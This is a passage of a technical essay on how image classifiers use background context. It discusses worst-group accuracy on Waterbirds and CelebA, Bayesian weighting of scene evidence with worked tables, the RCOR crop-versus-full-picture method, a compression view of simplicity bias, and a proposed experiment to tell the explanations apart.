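Kirichenko and colleagues trained the same network on Waterbirds with eight combinations of settings. Average accuracy ranged from 94.4% to 98.1%, and worst-group accuracy from 24.1% to 76.5%. The settings with the lowest average accuracy also had the lowest worst-group accuracy, partly because the average includes the rare groups.

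Average and worst-group accuracy can also move in opposite directions. On CelebA, a network trained from scratch had slightly higher average accuracy than one pretrained on ImageNet (95.7% against 95.3%) but lower worst-group accuracy (39.8% against 46.9%). Retraining the last layer on Waterbirds raised worst-group accuracy by 18 points and lowered the average from 98.1% to 94.2%.

Higher accuracy probably makes a model more robust only when the gain comes from recognising the object better rather than from making better use of the context. A single accuracy figure can't distinguish the two. In SpuriVerse, for example, even models that did well on ordinary questions often failed on the misleading pictures.

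### When context is good evidence

In the invented collection of dogs and cats, 95% of the dogs are outdoors and 95% of the cats are indoors. An indoor scene is therefore 19 times as likely with a cat as with a dog. Bayes' rule combines this with the evidence from the animal's appearance:

$$\frac{P(\text{dog}\mid\text{picture})}{P(\text{cat}\mid\text{picture})} = \frac{P(\text{dog})}{P(\text{cat})}\times\frac{P(\text{appearance}\mid\text{dog})}{P(\text{appearance}\mid\text{cat})}\times\frac{P(\text{scene}\mid\text{dog})}{P(\text{scene}\mid\text{cat})} .$$

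If there are equal numbers of dogs and cats, the first ratio on the right is 1. Suppose a blurred shape is nine times as likely to come from a dog as from a cat, and a clear view of a dog is 1,000 times as likely to.

| Animal's appearance | Scene | Odds, dog to cat | Probability of a dog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blurred, 9 to 1 for dog | Indoors | 9 to 19 | 32% |
| Blurred, 9 to 1 for dog | Outdoors | 171 to 1 | 99% |
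| Clear, 1,000 to 1 for dog | Indoors | 1,000 to 19 | 98% |

The best answer for the blurred animal indoors is "cat", even though it looks more like a dog. This answer will be wrong for some dogs, but it will be right more often than "dog" would be. The best answer for the clear animal is "dog". "Cat" would be the better answer only if the scene favoured cats by more than 1,000 to 1, which would require more than 99.9% of both cats and dogs to appear in their usual settings. Errors on clear generated pictures therefore count against the classifier if the generator has drawn the animal properly.

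The result changes if people who use the classifier photograph more dogs than cats. With three times as many dogs, the odds for the blurred animal become 27 to 19 in favour of a dog. The calculation also assumes that the scene and the animal's appearance are independent once the label is known. They may not be, because lapdogs are probably indoors more often than large dogs. If so, an indoor scene counts against a lapdog by less than 19 to 1.

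The same reasoning gives a rough limit on how much harm a misleading scene should do. Suppose the classifier gets a share $a$ right on plain backgrounds, and $z$ is the number of standard deviations that corresponds to $a$ on a normal curve, so that $\Phi(z)=a$. If the evidence from the animal, measured as a log-odds score, follows a normal curve for each label, a classifier that makes the best use of both kinds of evidence will be right on misleading scenes with probability

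$$\Phi\left(z-\frac{\ln 19}{2z}\right).$$

| Accuracy on plain backgrounds | Best-use accuracy on misleading scenes |
|---|---|
| 93.7% | 72% |
| 98% | 91% |
| 99% | 95% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% |

The first row uses the Waterbirds network's accuracy on plain grey. The network's worst-group accuracy in that experiment was 73.8%, close to the 72% the formula predicts. Allowing for the larger number of landbirds raises the prediction to about 77%, which is still close. The formula also predicts an average of 98.0% on the training mix, and the measured average in the main benchmark was 98.1%.

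The agreement may be partly luck, but it suggests that the network used backgrounds about as much as it should have, given how well it recognised birds and how often the backgrounds were right in training. It relied on them too much only for a test in which backgrounds carry no information. This is closer to D'Amour and colleagues' structural conflict than to a failure of training. The better repair might then be to make the network recognise birds more reliably, since the table shows that the harm from context shrinks quickly as recognition improves.

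A dog-versus-cat classifier with 98% accuracy on plain backgrounds and 81% on misleading ones would be a different case. If it gave the scene the right weight, it would get 91% on misleading backgrounds, so about ten points of the 17-point gap would come from giving the scene too much weight.

Janouskova, Gavrus and Matas argue in *Robust Context-Aware Object Recognition* (2025) that researchers have been too quick to treat context as harmful. They cite neuroscientific studies in which people use context to identify ambiguous objects. In an experiment they cite on part of ImageNet, a classifier trained only on backgrounds correctly identified nearly 75% of the images that a classifier trained only on objects got wrong. People seem able to use context without depending on it, since they made few errors on the strange scenes in ContraSense.

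Two of the researchers' examples show why a classifier needs information from both the object and its surroundings. CLIP labelled a tightly cropped car "plug" with 46% confidence but recognised it in the full picture with 80% confidence. It recognised a cropped apple with 99% confidence but labelled it a tennis ball in the full picture.

Their method, RCOR, uses a detector to find candidate objects without knowing their labels. A classifier labels each crop and the full picture separately. The program multiplies each crop's confidence $p$ by the detector's score $w$ for how clearly the crop contains an object, picks the crop with the highest product, and uses its label if

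$$w_{\text{crop}}\,p_{\text{crop}} > w_{\max}\,p_{\text{full}},$$

where $w_{\max}$ is the highest detector score in the picture. Otherwise, it uses the label for the full picture.

RCOR chooses the more confident source, which is not the same as applying Bayes' rule. If the crop of the blurred dog gave 90% for "dog", the full picture gave 68% for "cat", and the detector scores were equal, RCOR would answer "dog". This method loses some useful context but protects against misleading context. Janouskova and colleagues report that crops alone did better on unusual backgrounds and full pictures on ordinary ones, while the combination usually came close to the better of the two and often exceeded it.

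The strongest objection to relying on context is that its usefulness depends on where the pictures come from. A ratio of 19 to 1 describes only one collection. The researchers mention a cheetah photographed in South African snow and a generated dolphin on the moon, for which ordinary frequencies are no guide.

### More photographs can help and then hurt

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, connect simplicity bias with the use of context. They treat learning as a search for the shortest description of the training labels. With $N$ photographs, a rule costs

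$$L + N\,k$$

bits, where $L$ is the length of the rule itself and $k$ is the average number of extra bits needed per photograph because the rule predicts imperfectly. Complex rules have a large $L$, but it matters less as $N$ grows.

Suppose a scene rule has $L=100$ and $k=0.25$, an animal rule has $L=1{,}000$ and $k=0.05$, and a rule that combines the animal with detailed clues about the scene has $L=3{,}000$ and $k=0.01$. For $n$ photographs, the scene rule has the lowest total $L+kn$ up to $n=4{,}500$, the animal rule from there to 50,000, and the combined rule after that. More data would first make the classifier less dependent on context and then more dependent on it.

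Marty and colleagues tested this idea on handwritten digits with a misleading colour and a small pattern in the last column of pixels. The colour was easy to learn, while the patterns were more predictive but a network had to memorise many of them. The researchers report that networks switched from one feature to another in the order their theory predicts. It is an open question whether networks trained on photographs of animals do the same, especially when the animal is so clear that the scene adds almost no information.

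### An experiment to tell the explanations apart

A researcher could run an experiment for which the explanations predict different results. It would start by training ten dog-versus-cat classifiers from different random starting points on the same photographs, 95% of which show the animal in its usual setting. The test images would show real dogs and cats, with a sofa, a lawn or a plain grey wall painted around them by a generator. Each animal would appear in full detail and at several levels of blur. The researcher would then retrain each classifier's last layer on photographs of both animals in other places, such as kitchens and parks, with the same number of photographs for every pairing of animal and place.

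| Explanation | Clear animal, grey wall | Clear animal, misleading scene | Misleading scene, last layer retrained | Differences between runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The classifier never learned the animal | Poor | Poor | Poor | Small |
| It gives context too much weight | Good | Worse than the formula allows | Good | Small |
| The data fit several rules equally well | Varies | Varies | Varies | Large |
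| It uses context as evidence | Good | About what the formula allows | Slightly better | Small |

The blurred pictures also help test whether the classifier uses context as evidence. If it does, the scene should change many answers when the animal is blurred and few when it is clear. If the scene changes answers just as often for clear animals, the classifier isn't adjusting for how clearly the animal is visible.

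A grey wall may be unfamiliar to the classifier, so the researcher should also measure accuracy on ordinary scenes that favour neither animal. Half of the classifiers should start from ImageNet features and half from scratch, because good results on the grey wall could otherwise show only that the network had already learned from ImageNet what dogs and cats look like.
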